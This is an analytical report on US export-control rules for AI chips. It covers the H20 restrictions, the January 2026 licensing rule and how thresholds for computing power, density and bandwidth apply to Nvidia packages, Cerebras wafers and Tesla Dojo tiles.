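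### A reply that does not match the rule

One passage in the 2023 document appears to contradict all this. A commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to define "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" and explain how exporters should calculate it. Under Topic 21, BIS replied that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090".

Neither paragraph a nor paragraph b of 3A090 mentions a transfer rate, and neither do the four technical notes that the reply cites for greater clarity. The phrase remains only in the less strict entry, 3A991.p, with its old threshold of 150 GB/s. Elsewhere, the same document describes the new 3A090 only in terms of TPP and density, and an official told reporters that a chip would face restrictions if it exceeded "either of the two parameters".

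The reply did not give the commenter a definition, and it changes nothing in practice because exporters have to follow the control text. It may be left over from an earlier draft. The document has other inconsistencies like this, such as references to a Note 4 to 3A090 when the entry has only three notes.

### The H20 and the letters of April 2025

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, gave up computing power and kept the links. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) lists 296 teraflops, a performance density of 2.9 and memory bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s. TweakTown does not give the bit length, but 8 bits fits the other figures:

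296 × 8 = 2,368 TPP

2,368 ÷ 814 mm² = 2.91

The H20's TPP is 32 below the 2,400 threshold. Had it reached that threshold, its density would have put it in tier b. It has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but about a fifth more memory bandwidth. 3DTested's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* reports that it also kept the full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. This is a weak source, but the only one found for this figure.

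Such a chip is poor value for training but much better at generating text. When a model writes its answer token by token, the GPU spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 but faster memory, and SemiAnalysis finds that it produces materially more tokens per second on this kind of work.

In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of the H20 to China without changing the published thresholds. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that it now needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". According to the filing, as quoted by TipRanks, the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and the requirement would last indefinitely. Fortune (2025) reports that the restriction also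 covered AMD's MI308.

Link speed was again a criterion, this time with no threshold for computing power. Read literally, the wording covers a chip with the H20's link speed and very little computing power. But Nvidia's filing gives no numbers, so outsiders have to take the H20's specifications as the limits: 4.0 TB/s for memory, and for links either 900 GB/s (NVLink alone) or 1,028 GB/s (with PCIe). The filing also does not explain how a maker should calculate a "combination" of the two. A letter lets the government act within days, but competitors who never receive it cannot know the exact limits.

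The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, supported the supercomputer argument. It argued that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility that very likely broke the existing supercomputer limits, and thought DeepSeek's V3 cluster probably broke them too. Those limits apply to a whole machine, so a seller of single chips can't easily tell when a customer exceeds them.

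The government later relented in part. According to its annual report, Nvidia received licenses for some Chinese customers in August 2025 and earned about $60 million from H20 sales under them, compared with a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

### January 2026: links as a number to report

Under the January 2026 rule, a chip below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth can avoid the presumption of denial for exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the H200 as an example, which has 15,832 TPP and 4,800 GB/s, about three-quarters of each limit. Nvidia received a license to ship small amounts of the H200 in February 2026, but had earned nothing under the license when it filed its annual report.

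The rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, but the figure an applicant reports becomes the limit for that license. A laboratory must test a sample from each shipment and confirm that the chips perform "at or below" the stated figures. The applicant must also explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch, which would bring a variant like the H800 to the agency's attention. Officials review applications case by case and can object to the reported bandwidth.

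The rule supplies the definition that the commenter requested in 2023. The definition includes connections over a system bus such as PCIe and excludes traffic to other ICs on the same package.

"Total DRAM bandwidth" covers traffic between the chip and dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the standard type of working memory. It includes traffic to memory stacks inside the package and to separate memory chips on the board. Applicants must include in DRAM bandwidth any DRAM traffic they leave out of interconnect bandwidth. Memory on the processor's die is a different type and counts toward neither figure, which matters for wafer-scale chips.

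### Two dies in one package

Nvidia's Blackwell generation puts two large processor dies in one package and joins them with a very fast link. Whether this link counts as interconnect depends on the rule and on what it treats as an integrated circuit.

| | 2022 definition | 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| The whole package is one IC | Link is internal and does not count | Link is internal and does not count |
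| Each die is an IC | Link counts | Exclusion removes the link |

The 2022 text counted traffic to all other ICs, wherever they were, except volatile memories. A regulator could have argued that each Blackwell die was an IC and that the link between the dies counted toward the 600 GB/s threshold. The 2026 definition rules out that argument.

BIS may not have had processor dies in mind when it wrote the exclusion. The 2026 rule calls stacked memory "copackaged DRAM ICs", so the exclusion's obvious purpose is to keep memory traffic out of the interconnect figure. The 2022 rule did this by naming volatile memory. The new wording is broader and also covers a second processor.

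Only traffic that leaves the package remains in the interconnect figure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the bidirectional NVLink bandwidth of Blackwell's B200 as 1,800 GB/s. An applicant would report this plus PCIe bandwidth for the package, or roughly half as much for each die. Both figures are far above 600 GB/s, so the old threshold would still cover the chip.

Counting each die separately would not bring Blackwell's top models under the 21,000 TPP limit on computing power either. The Institute for Progress describes the B30A, a chip Nvidia proposed for China, as half of the flagship B300 and more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, so one die's share of a B300 is more than 28,400.

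A weaker design, however, could benefit from being counted as two ICs. Suppose a package holds two dies, each with 15,000 TPP and 4,000 GB/s of bandwidth to its own memory stacks. As one IC, the package has 30,000 TPP and 8,000 GB/s and exceeds both limits. If the dies count as separate ICs, each is within the TPP limit.

The memory limit is harder to avoid by splitting a chip. Each die can also reach the other die's memory through the link between them. This traffic does not count as interconnect, so it must count as DRAM bandwidth, and a fast enough link brings each die's total back to 8,000 GB/s. BIS wrote the memory definition so that splitting a chip gives no advantage, but did not do the same for TPP.

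BIS does not appear to have published a classification that settles whether a two-die processor package is one IC or two. The better reading is that it is one, because the definition of performance density adds up the area of all "logic dies" on a chip, which makes sense only if an IC can contain several. It is less clear whether something like Tesla's Dojo tile, with its 25 chips, is legally one IC.

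On either reading, moving processors from neighboring packages into one still lowers the reported interconnect bandwidth, as it did for the eight small chips in the earlier example. Package size limits how many processors a maker can combine this way, but packages are growing. A processor that fills a whole wafer achieves the same effect without any packaging.

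## Cerebras: a whole wafer as one chip

Cerebras, a Californian company founded in 2016, sells processors that each take up most of a wafer. Cerebras (2026) explains in the prospectus for its stock market listing that communication is thousands of times faster on a chip than between chips, so the best way to reduce delays is to keep data on the chip. Little data needs to leave such a processor, so a cap on chip-to-chip bandwidth has little effect on it.

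### Making one chip out of a wafer

A lithography machine prints the same pattern across a wafer one field at a time, and no field can be much larger than an H100's die. Chipmakers normally saw along the narrow strips between fields to get individual dies. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole and adds wires across the strips, so circuits on either side connect much as they do within a field. According to Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO*, the company worked out the process with TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that is its only manufacturer.

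The finished chip has an area of 46,225 mm², equal to a square 215 mm on a side and about two-thirds the area of a standard 300 mm wafer. The prospectus calls it 58 times larger than "the leading GPU", but an illustration in the same document puts the silicon in Nvidia's B200 at about 1,600 mm², which makes the ratio about 29. The larger ratio apparently counts only one of the B200's two dies.

Every wafer has some defects. Makers of ordinary chips throw away the dies that don't work, but Cerebras would have to throw away the whole wafer. It therefore uses very small processor cores and prints more of them than it needs. According to Lockwood, the current wafer, the WSE-3, has about 970,000 cores, of which Cerebras enables 900,000. Each core takes up less than 0.05 mm². The H100 has 132 streaming multiprocessors on 814 mm², or about 6 mm² each, so a defect that disables one of them wastes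 over a hundred times as much silicon. On the wafer, spare connections carry data around a defective core, and programs can treat the working cores as a regular grid.

### Training with weights stored outside the wafer

The WSE-3 has 44 GB of memory, all on the wafer, next to the cores. That is far too little to hold GPT-3's 350 GB of parameters. For models this large, Cerebras uses weight streaming, which keeps the parameters in a separate memory unit and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time instead of splitting the model across processors.

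The wafer holds the intermediate results for the current batch of text. When the parameters (weights) of the first layer arrive, the cores apply them to the whole batch, discard them and receive those of the next layer. After the last layer, the parameters arrive again, with the layers in reverse order. The wafer calculates gradients, which show how each parameter should change, and sends them to the memory unit, which updates its copy of the parameters. TweakTown's *Cerebras WSE-3 wafer-scale AI chip* lists memory units of 1.5 TB to 1,200 TB and a maximum model size of 24 trillion parameters.

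A rough calculation for GPT-3 shows how little this method asks of the links. In each training step the parameters enter the wafer twice, at an off-wafer speed of 150 GB/s in each direction:

2 × 350 GB ÷ 150 GB/s ≈ 4.7 seconds

The gradients travel the other way and need only half as long. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. With 3 million tokens in a step, and a peak speed that works out below at about 15.8 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second), the arithmetic takes far longer than the transfer:

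6 × 175 billion × 3 million ÷ 15.8 petaflops ≈ 199 seconds

The incoming link is busy for just over 2 percent of that time, so a link ten times slower would still keep up. Splitting a model's layers across GPUs creates traffic that grows with every token, whereas the traffic in weight streaming depends on the size of the model, so a larger batch gives the wafer more work per byte received.

Off-wafer links matter more when many wafers train one model. The wafers can divide the tokens, but each still needs every parameter. In the GPT-3 example, 42 wafers would cut the computing time to 4.7 seconds, and adding more would not shorten the step. Because real programs run below peak speed, it would take more than 42 wafers to reach that limit, and a larger batch would also raise the number. A strict cap on off-wafer bandwidth could therefore limit a cluster of wafers while leaving a single wafer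 almost unaffected.

### Three generations, and a misleading total

The previous wafer, the WSE-2, had 850,000 cores and 40 GB of memory on the same area. Cerebras's newest system, the CS-4, went on sale in August 2026 with three wafers called WSE-3 Turbo. According to SemiAnalysis, these are the same silicon as the WSE-3 running at twice the clock speed, which better power delivery and cooling make possible. The hardware review site ServeTheHome lists figures for both systems, from which the values for a single wafer follow:

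| Per wafer | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| On-chip memory | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| On-chip memory bandwidth | 21.6 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s |
| Fabric bandwidth | 26.7 PB/s | 53.5 PB/s |
| Off-wafer bandwidth (probably one direction) | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s |

The fabric is the wiring that carries data between cores, and its bandwidth is the figure most prone to false comparison. Cerebras advertises it as 214 petabits per second, which is 26,750 TB/s. Wccftech's *Cerebras Intros 3rd Gen Wafer-Scale Chip For AI* presents this as 3,715 times the figure for an H100. That ratio implies an H100 figure of 7.2 TB/s, which is the NVLink bandwidth of eight H100s. The ratio for one H100 would be almost 30,000, but it would be no more useful, because NVLink carries data between GPUs rather than between cores on a chip.

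The wafer's total fabric bandwidth is the sum of a huge number of very short links, and works out to about 30 GB/s for each of the 900,000 cores. Data going to the other side of the wafer must pass through hundreds of cores and use some bandwidth at each one. In an NVL72 rack, by contrast, a GPU can send data to any other GPU through the switches at full NVLink speed.

A better comparison is how much data can cross the middle of each machine. If the WSE-3's cores form a square grid, each side has about 950 cores. If each core also splits its 30 GB/s evenly among four neighbors, 950 links of about 7.4 GB/s cross the middle, for a total of 7 TB/s, or 14 TB/s if Cerebras's figure counts only one direction. Half of the GPUs in a Vera Rubin NVL72 can exchange 108 TB/s with the other half, counting both directions. By this estimate, the rack can move 8 to 15 times as much data across its middle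 as the wafer, even though the wafer's advertised total bandwidth is more than 100 times the rack's.

The Rubin rack also has far more computing power than the WSE-3. Sixteen H100s are a closer match, and if NVLink connected them all, two groups of eight could exchange 7.2 TB/s. The wafer's bandwidth is thus in the normal range for its computing power when data have to travel far. The wafer performs best on programs that place related work on neighboring cores.

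### Below the 2022 link threshold

The 2022 version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it had both a computing score of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s to other chips. TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* gives the WSE-2's speed as 7,500 teraflops at 16 bits:

7,500 × 16 = 120,000

That is 25 times the computing threshold. The link test gives the opposite result, because the fabric connects parts of a single IC and only off-wafer traffic counts. SemiAnalysis lists the CS-3, which contains one WSE-3, at 1.2 Tb/s, equal to ServeTheHome's figure of 150 GB/s. Network speeds normally refer to one direction, so the two-way total is 300 GB/s, half the 600 GB/s threshold. The older WSE-2 would have needed links twice as fast as the WSE-3's to reach the threshold, which is very unlikely.

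On this reading, the most powerful AI processor on the market was outside 3A090 until November 2023 and fell under the much milder 3A991.p, while Nvidia needed a license to sell A100s to China. Cerebras does not appear to have used this opening. Tom's Hardware's *China could have access to the largest AI chips ever made* reports that the company had criticized Nvidia for helping to "arm" Chinese companies with GPUs.

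The WSE-3 Turbo would be a harder case under the same test. Its off-wafer rate of 2.4 Tb/s is 300 GB/s in each direction, or 600 GB/s in total, which is exactly the threshold. The WSE-3, which has the same silicon but a slower clock, would fall outside the rule. A regulator might argue that the WSE-3 is covered too, because the 2022 text included chips "programmable to have" the higher rate. Cerebras could answer that the faster clock requires new power and cooling equipment as well as a change of settings. If the published figures already count both directions, the Turbo's total is 300 GB/s, half the threshold.

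### Far above the 2023 threshold

The October 2023 rule removed the link test, leaving only TPP and performance density. Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops for the WSE-3, but this figure assumes sparsity. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* notes the same about the CS-4's 750 petaflops. TPP requires the dense rate, which has to be estimated.

One way to estimate the WSE-3's dense speed is to assume that its advertised speed exceeds it by the same factor as the WSE-2's. Tom's Hardware describes a Cerebras supercomputer with 54 million cores, or about 64 WSE-2 wafers, and an advertised speed of 4,000 petaflops. That is 62.5 petaflops per wafer, 8.3 times the WSE-2's dense figure of 7.5. Dividing the WSE-3's advertised 125 petaflops by the same factor gives an estimate of 15 petaflops.

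The other way starts from the cores. A WSE-2 core has about 47 kilobytes of memory, and TechInsights reports 12 kilobytes for each multiply-accumulate unit, so a core must have four units. To reach 7.5 petaflops they have to run at 1.1 GHz. If Cerebras doubled the units to eight per core in the WSE-3 and kept the clock speed, the dense rate is:

900,000 × 8 × 2 × 1.1 GHz = 15.84 petaflops

The two estimates are only about 5 percent apart, and either leads to the same classification. The second gives:

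15,840 × 16 = 253,440 TPP

253,440 ÷ 46,225 mm² = 5.48

The on-chip memory does not reduce the area in this calculation, because it is part of the logic die.

| | Petaflops at 16 bits | TPP | Performance density | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-2, dense | 7.5 | 120,000 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| WSE-3, dense (estimate) | 15.8 | 253,440 | 5.5 | 16 |
| WSE-3, advertised | 125 | 2,000,000 | 43.3 | 126 |
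| WSE-3 Turbo, dense (estimate) | 31.7 | 506,880 | 11.0 | 32 |

Every version is far above 4,800 TPP, so all are in the strict tier, 3A090.a. Using the advertised speed by mistake would not change the tier, but it would make one wafer look equivalent to 126 H100s instead of 16, which matters for any rule that adds up computing power.

Wccftech's comparison of the WSE-3 with the H100 contains two errors that partly cancel out. It divides 125 petaflops by the H100's 3,958 teraflops and gets a ratio of about 31. The Cerebras figure includes a sparsity factor of about eight and the Nvidia figure a factor of two, which makes the ratio too high by a factor of four. The Cerebras figure is also for 16-bit numbers and the Nvidia figure for 8-bit ones, which makes the ratio too low by a factor of two. Correcting both errors gives a ratio of about 16.

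The density of 5.48 is less than a third of the H100's 19.45 and just below the 5.92 at which the rule becomes stricter for small chips. TechInsights reports that Cerebras withheld the WSE-2's computing speed for years because it compared badly with leading GPUs per watt and per unit of area. With a density this low, cutting up the wafer would have changed its legal status:

| | Whole WSE-3 | Cut into 60 chips | Cut into 160 chips |
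|---|---|---|---|
| Area of each chip | 46,225 mm² | 770 mm² | 289 mm² |
| TPP of each chip | 253,440 | 4,224 | 1,584 |
| Performance density | 5.48 | 5.48 | 5.48 |
| Status as a data-center chip | Tier a | Tier b | Outside |

For sales to China, the 60 chips would have needed only a notification to BIS instead of a license. This is partly reasonable, because the separate chips would lack the wiring that makes the wafer useful for large models. But the rule counts computing power per IC, so it would treat the 60 chips the same way even if a buyer reconnected them with excellent links. The WSE-3 Turbo's density of 11 leaves less room for such designs, because any piece with at least 1,600 TPP would be in tier a.

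### Memory that the January 2026 rule does not count

The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of sales to China only for chips below 21,000 TPP. The WSE-3 has about 12 times that limit, so it does not qualify.

The wafer would fall within the rule's memory limit of 6,500 GB/s, which covers only DRAM bandwidth. Its on-chip memory bandwidth of 21.6 PB/s is more than 3,300 times that figure, but it doesn't count because the memory is static random access memory (SRAM) built into the processor. The parameters streamed in from outside do come from DRAM, but they pass through a network first, so applicants and BIS might disagree about whether that traffic counts as DRAM bandwidth. Even if all off-wafer traffic counted, the total would be 300 GB/s, or about 5 percent of the limit.

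A smaller chip of the same type could stay within both limits. One-thirteenth of a WSE-3 would have about 19,500 TPP, 3.4 GB of memory and 1,660 TB/s of memory bandwidth, nearly 350 times that of the H200. It would generate text extremely fast but store very little data. Storing GPT-3 would take 104 of these chips, and the rule does not limit the speed of the links between them.

This matters in practice because other companies also make chips that rely on SRAM. Nvidia's Groq 3, for example, has on-chip bandwidth more than ten times the DRAM limit, and none of it would count toward that limit.

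### Sales to the United Arab Emirates

Cerebras's export record mostly involves two related customers in Abu Dhabi, the technology group G42 and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). G42 provided 85 percent of the company's revenue in 2024. In 2025, MBZUAI provided 62 percent and G42 provided 24 percent, according to Cerebras's *Risk Factors* (2026), part of the registration statement for its listing.

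American officials worried about G42's connections with Chinese companies, including Huawei. Tom's Hardware, citing the *New York Times*, describes concern at the CIA that G42 could pass on American technology and that Chinese organizations might train models on its planned Cerebras supercomputers abroad. G42 said it was committed to following US rules and would replace its Huawei hardware with Cerebras equipment.

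Much of the hardware stayed in the United States. G42 and Cerebras built the first machine of their Condor Galaxy network in Santa Clara, California. Semafor's *US chipmaker and key Abu Dhabi AI partner plots UAE expansion* (2025) reports that G42 used the network to train its Arabic language model, Jais, and that in late 2024 the company had four times as much computing capacity in the US as in the UAE. The chip rules apply to shipments, so G42 could use these wafers remotely without anyone exporting them. *Risk Factors* mentions a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that could affect this remote use.

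In October 2023, BIS extended the license requirement to more countries, including the UAE. Constellation Research reports that Cerebras had a license for CS-2 systems there when it first filed to go public in 2024. By 2026 it had licenses to supply G42 and MBZUAI with the CS-2, the CS-3 and the future CS-4. The licenses require both Cerebras and the customer to take "rigorous" measures against diversion and misuse, and BIS can revoke them even after Cerebras has built the machines.

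The filing states that the October 2023 requirements cover "certain components of our products" but does not name a control entry in that passage. This wording fits the calculation above, by which the wafer would be the controlled IC under 3A090.a and the complete system would fall under 4A090 because it contains the wafer. BIS does not appear to have published a classification of any Cerebras product, so this classification is an inference from the text. The licenses do show that Cerebras needs permission to ship its systems to the UAE, whichever entry applies.

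The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a BIS rule in force since 10 July 2026, lets UAE government agencies receive advanced AI chips without a license. It also lets G42 and its subsidiary Core42 do so, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. BIS expects the two firms to become US companies by then or apply again.

The rule does not name MBZUAI, the university that was Cerebras's largest customer in 2025. MBZUAI would be exempt if it counts as a government agency, but the exemption excludes state-owned corporations and organizations that merely receive government grants. If it is not exempt, it still depends on Cerebras's existing licenses or a new approval.

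Cerebras is not on the list of approved American companies either. Semafor reported in October 2025 that Cerebras wanted 40 megawatts of computing capacity in Abu Dhabi. If Cerebras ran such a site itself, it would be the recipient of its own wafers and would need a license. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, all Cerebras customers, are on the list and could receive the same wafers without a license, as long as every end user is also approved. Because the rule exempts buyers rather than products, the wafer's size and link speed don't affect the result.

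### Wafers and GPUs in one service

Cerebras now markets its wafers mainly for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. The Next Web reports that in August 2026 OpenAI introduced an "Ultrafast" mode that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model about 14 times faster on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI has agreed to deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems in a deal worth more than $20 billion. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that by November Cerebras had an order backlog of $26 billion and had added Microsoft as a customer.

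Unlike training, inference requires keeping all of a model's parameters on the wafers. The model generates its answer one token at a time, and streaming the parameters in from outside for every token would be far too slow. A large model therefore needs many wafers. In *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, Cerebras promises more than 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 10 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model would fill 228 wafers, or 76 CS-4 systems.

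These wafers must exchange a small amount of data for each token. A token in DeepSeek's V3 is about 7,000 numbers, or 14 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Sending it over a 150 GB/s link takes about 0.1 microseconds, while the delay between two wafers was 5 microseconds in the CS-3 and is 2 in the CS-4. For a single token, delay matters much more than bandwidth, and none of the US chip rules limits delay. With many users at once, traffic grows and bandwidth starts to matter again.

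A model processes the prompt before it generates an answer, and GPUs are better suited to this first stage. The processor can work on all the prompt's tokens at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each parameter it reads from memory. Generating the answer takes little arithmetic per parameter but constant memory access, which suits the wafer. Several companies now split the two stages between different chips. In July 2026, AMD announced that it would pair its Helios racks with Cerebras's wafers (Shilov, *AMD and Cerebras partner on low-latency, high-throughput AI inference*, 2026). Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026) describes a similar pairing with Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

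On 1 December 2026, Nvidia and Cerebras announced a combined system in which GB300 NVL72 racks from the Blackwell generation process the prompts and CS-3 wafers generate the answers (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia's Dynamo software coordinates the two stages. The GPUs store their results for the prompt in a key-value cache, which the wafers need before they can start. *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job* (Peddie, 2026) reports that a Cerebras program called KVPortal transfers the cache. Customers have begun to install the system in their own data centers, and the companies plan versions with Vera Rubin racks and the CS-4 and CS-5 for 2027.

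A chip rule treats the GPUs and the wafers in this system separately, and both are far above its TPP threshold. A cluster rule would have to specify whether they count as one cluster. Nvidia describes the design as "a single interconnected cluster", and completing a user's request requires both parts. But much less data passes between the two parts than within either. A CS-3 can exchange at most 300 GB/s with everything outside it, a tenth of what one Rubin GPU exchanges over NVLink.

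The type of connection may also change. According to StorageReview, the CS-4 uses standard Ethernet to connect to other companies' processors and Cerebras's own Direct Wafer Links to join wafers without a switch, even in different racks. Nvidia and Cerebras are also exploring NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' chips connect to Nvidia's NVLink. Under the 2006 supercomputer guidance, exporters would have counted wafers joined by Direct Wafer Links, or wafers and GPUs joined by NVLink, together, but would have counted them separately if only Ethernet connected them.

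## Tesla Dojo: one tile or 25 chips

Tesla designed the Dojo supercomputer to train the driving software in its cars. It made Dojo's training tile, a wafer-sized processor, by cutting wafers into ordinary dies and joining 25 of them together. Cerebras leaves the wafer uncut, so its processor is clearly one chip. A Dojo tile could legally be one integrated circuit or 25, and its TPP is 25 times higher if it counts as one.

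### How the tile is built

Tesla's processor die, the D1, contains 354 copies of a core that Tesla designed itself, according to xpu.pub (2025). TSMC places 25 dies that have already passed testing on a wafer-sized carrier, in five rows of five, and fills the gaps with dummies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's wafer-sized Dojo processor is in production*. It connects the dies into a tile by integrated fan-out, which builds layers of fine wiring across all of them. Tesla engineers Chang, Kurian and colleagues add in their presentation *Super-Compute System Scaling for ML Training* that the tile has 40 input/output dies and comes as a module with its own power supply and cooling.

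TSMC tests the dies first, so Tesla does not have to rely on spare cores as Cerebras does. If 80 percent of dies work, the chance that 25 neighboring dies all work is 0.8^25, or about 0.4 percent. SemiAnalysis's *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion* calls the early testing an advantage over Cerebras's method.

The method is also very expensive. SemiAnalysis' *The Tesla Dojo Chip Is Impressive* explains that Tesla had little choice, because an ordinary package has too few pins for the D1's links, and TSMC's other advanced packages could hold only two or three maximum-size dies.

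| | One D1 | Whole tile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits | 360 teraflops | 9 petaflops |
| On-chip memory | 0.44 GB | 11 GB |
| Bandwidth at the edge (direction not stated) | about 8 TB/s | 36 TB/s |

The tile's figures come from Chang and colleagues, and dividing its speed and memory by 25 gives the D1's. The D1's bandwidth comes from SemiAnalysis' *Tesla Dojo*, which counts 576 links of 112 gigabits per second, or about 2 TB/s for each of the die's four sides. SemiAnalysis doubted Tesla's claim of 4 TB/s per side, and Tesla's later figures support that doubt. Chang and colleagues put the bandwidth across the middle of the tile at 10 TB/s, which is 2 TB/s for each of the five pairs of dies that a line across the tile separates.

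Tesla also gave the tile 36 TB/s of outside bandwidth, at least 120 times the 300 GB/s that a Cerebras WSE-3 exchanges with the outside, counting both directions. Tiles can therefore sit edge to edge and work on the same layer of a model. Tesla spreads a single copy of the model's parameters over the whole system, copies each layer's parameters to the tiles that need them just before use, and then discards the copies. Interface cards at the edges of the group of tiles provide additional memory. Five cards on one tile edge hold 160 GB and deliver 4.5 TB/s.

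Because of these links, the 2022 chip rule would have covered Dojo whether bandwidth was measured at the edge of one D1 chip or of the whole tile. One D1 has about 13 times the rule's bandwidth threshold of 600 GB/s, and the tile has 60 times. A larger package lowers the bandwidth at its edge only if the designer keeps most of the traffic inside, as Cerebras does.

### What US law calls an integrated circuit

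The control entry for AI chips, 3A090, applies to "integrated circuits", but the US export rules have no general definition of that term. BIS's *Part 772*, the list of definitions as it stood in August 2026, instead defines several kinds of integrated circuit, along with the electronic assembly. Three of these definitions fit different parts of a Dojo tile:

| Term | Main condition | What it fits |
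|---|---|---|
| Monolithic integrated circuit | Circuit elements "in or on a single semiconducting piece of material" | One D1 |
| Multichip integrated circuit | Two or more monolithic ICs "bonded to a common 'substrate'" | The 25 joined dies |
| Electronic assembly | Connected parts, "replaceable as an entity and normally capable of being disassembled" | The complete tile with power and cooling |

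An uncut Cerebras wafer is a single piece of silicon, so it fits the first definition despite its size.

The second definition supports treating the 25 dies as one IC. A multichip integrated circuit is, by its name, an integrated circuit, and under 3A090 exporters must add up TPP over "all processing units on the integrated circuit". Engineers use a similar term for the tile, which All About Circuits calls a multi-chip module. Under *Part 772*, one processor can also consist of several dies. It defines a "microprocessor microcircuit" as a monolithic or multichip IC, and includes sets of chips designed to work together as one.

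The definition of performance density supports treating a Dojo tile as one IC, as it does for Nvidia's two-die packages. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023) confirm that exporters must count every advanced logic chiplet in a package and every level of stacked logic dies.

The opposite argument is that the tile holds 25 ICs. Each D1 meets the first definition by itself, and joining it to others doesn't change that. In the same answers, BIS describes a chiplet as "a tiny integrated circuit", so a die apparently remains an IC inside a package. BIS also says that a chiplet contains a "well-defined subset of functionality", which suggests a part of a processor, whereas each of the tile's 25 D1s is a complete processor. An exporter could also argue that the tile has no "common substrate", because the fan-out process builds wiring over the dies and needs no separate base to mount them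 on.

The exporter could then call the whole tile an electronic assembly. BIS's answers refer to assemblies containing integrated circuits "any of which meets or exceeds the limits", so the tile would be controlled only if a single D1 chip was controlled on its own.

The tile fits this description less well than a circuit board does. A technician can remove a chip from a board, and can presumably take the power and cooling parts off a tile, but the dies in a fan-out package are not meant to be separated. *Part 772* makes the same distinction in requiring a hybrid integrated circuit to be "not normally capable of being disassembled". The complete tile can therefore be an electronic assembly that contains one multichip IC.

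On balance, the definitions favor treating the Dojo tile as one IC. The "substrate" argument is the strongest objection, but it depends on a manufacturing detail that does not affect what the tile can do. This is an interpretation, since BIS does not appear to have published a classification of the tile.

### Where the reading decides the outcome

The TPP on each reading follows from the speeds at 16 bits:

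One D1: 360 × 16 = 5,760 TPP

Whole tile: 9,000 × 16 = 144,000 TPP

Tesla lists the same speed for its 8-bit format, but that speed gives only half the score at 8 bits, so the 16-bit figure counts. The D1 alone scores above the 4,800 threshold, which puts it in the strict tier, 3A090.a. The tile scores 30 times the threshold, or about nine H100-equivalents. Exporting either one to China requires a license.

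The chance of getting that license depends on whether the tile counts as 25 ICs or as one. Each D1's TPP is about a quarter of the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule, and its memory is all SRAM, which the rule does not count, so a tile treated as 25 ICs would meet the rule's technical limits. If the tile were treated as one IC, its TPP would be almost seven times the limit, and BIS would presume denial.

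With weaker dies, the reading also decides whether 3A090 applies at all. Suppose a maker builds a similar tile from 25 dies of 800 mm² each, used in data centers, and ignore the input/output dies:

| TPP of each die | TPP of all 25 | Status as 25 ICs | Status as one IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,760 | 144,000 | Tier a | Tier a |
| 3,000 | 75,000 | Tier b | Tier a |
| 1,500 | 37,500 | Outside | Tier a |
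| 190 | 4,750 | Outside | Outside |

In the third row, each die runs at about 94 teraflops at 16 bits, roughly a quarter of the D1's speed. The 25 dies together have the computing power of 2.4 H100s. If they are separate ICs, none reaches the 1,600 TPP floor, and the tile also falls outside 4A090. For almost any die between 192 and 4,800 TPP, treating the tile as one IC gives a different result from treating it as 25.

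Treating the tile as one IC still leaves a gap, because the dies are separate before assembly. A customer could order dies of 1,500 TPP from a chip factory, receive them as uncontrolled parts, and have another company join them into a tile.

### Counting transistors in the final package

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that a customer could order a die just below a warning level and hire a packaging company to build it into a product above the 3A090 limits. Chip foundries also had trouble checking customers' claims about a chip's speed. BIS therefore chose to use the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, which are easier to verify.

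Under the foundry rule, as BIS (2025) calls the relevant note to 3A090.a a "presumption", a foundry or packaging company must assume that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a data-center chip in the strict tier. From 31 January 2025, chips under this presumption needed a license for every destination, as BIS (2025) confirmed in a follow-up the next month. The 2025 text gives three ways to overcome the presumption:

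- An approved or authorized chip designer provides a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip is below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the final package has few enough transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list confirms the same.

The limit for the second and third ways is 30 billion transistors. It rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 for packages without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory used next to AI processors. The text gives no figure for 2028.

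The transistor count covers every advanced logic die in the final package. The company can calculate each die's count by multiplying its area by the process's maximum transistor density, or estimate it from the design file. If a process allows 100 million transistors per mm², a 250 mm² die has at most 25 billion and stays below the limit, but two of these dies in one package have 50 billion and exceed it.

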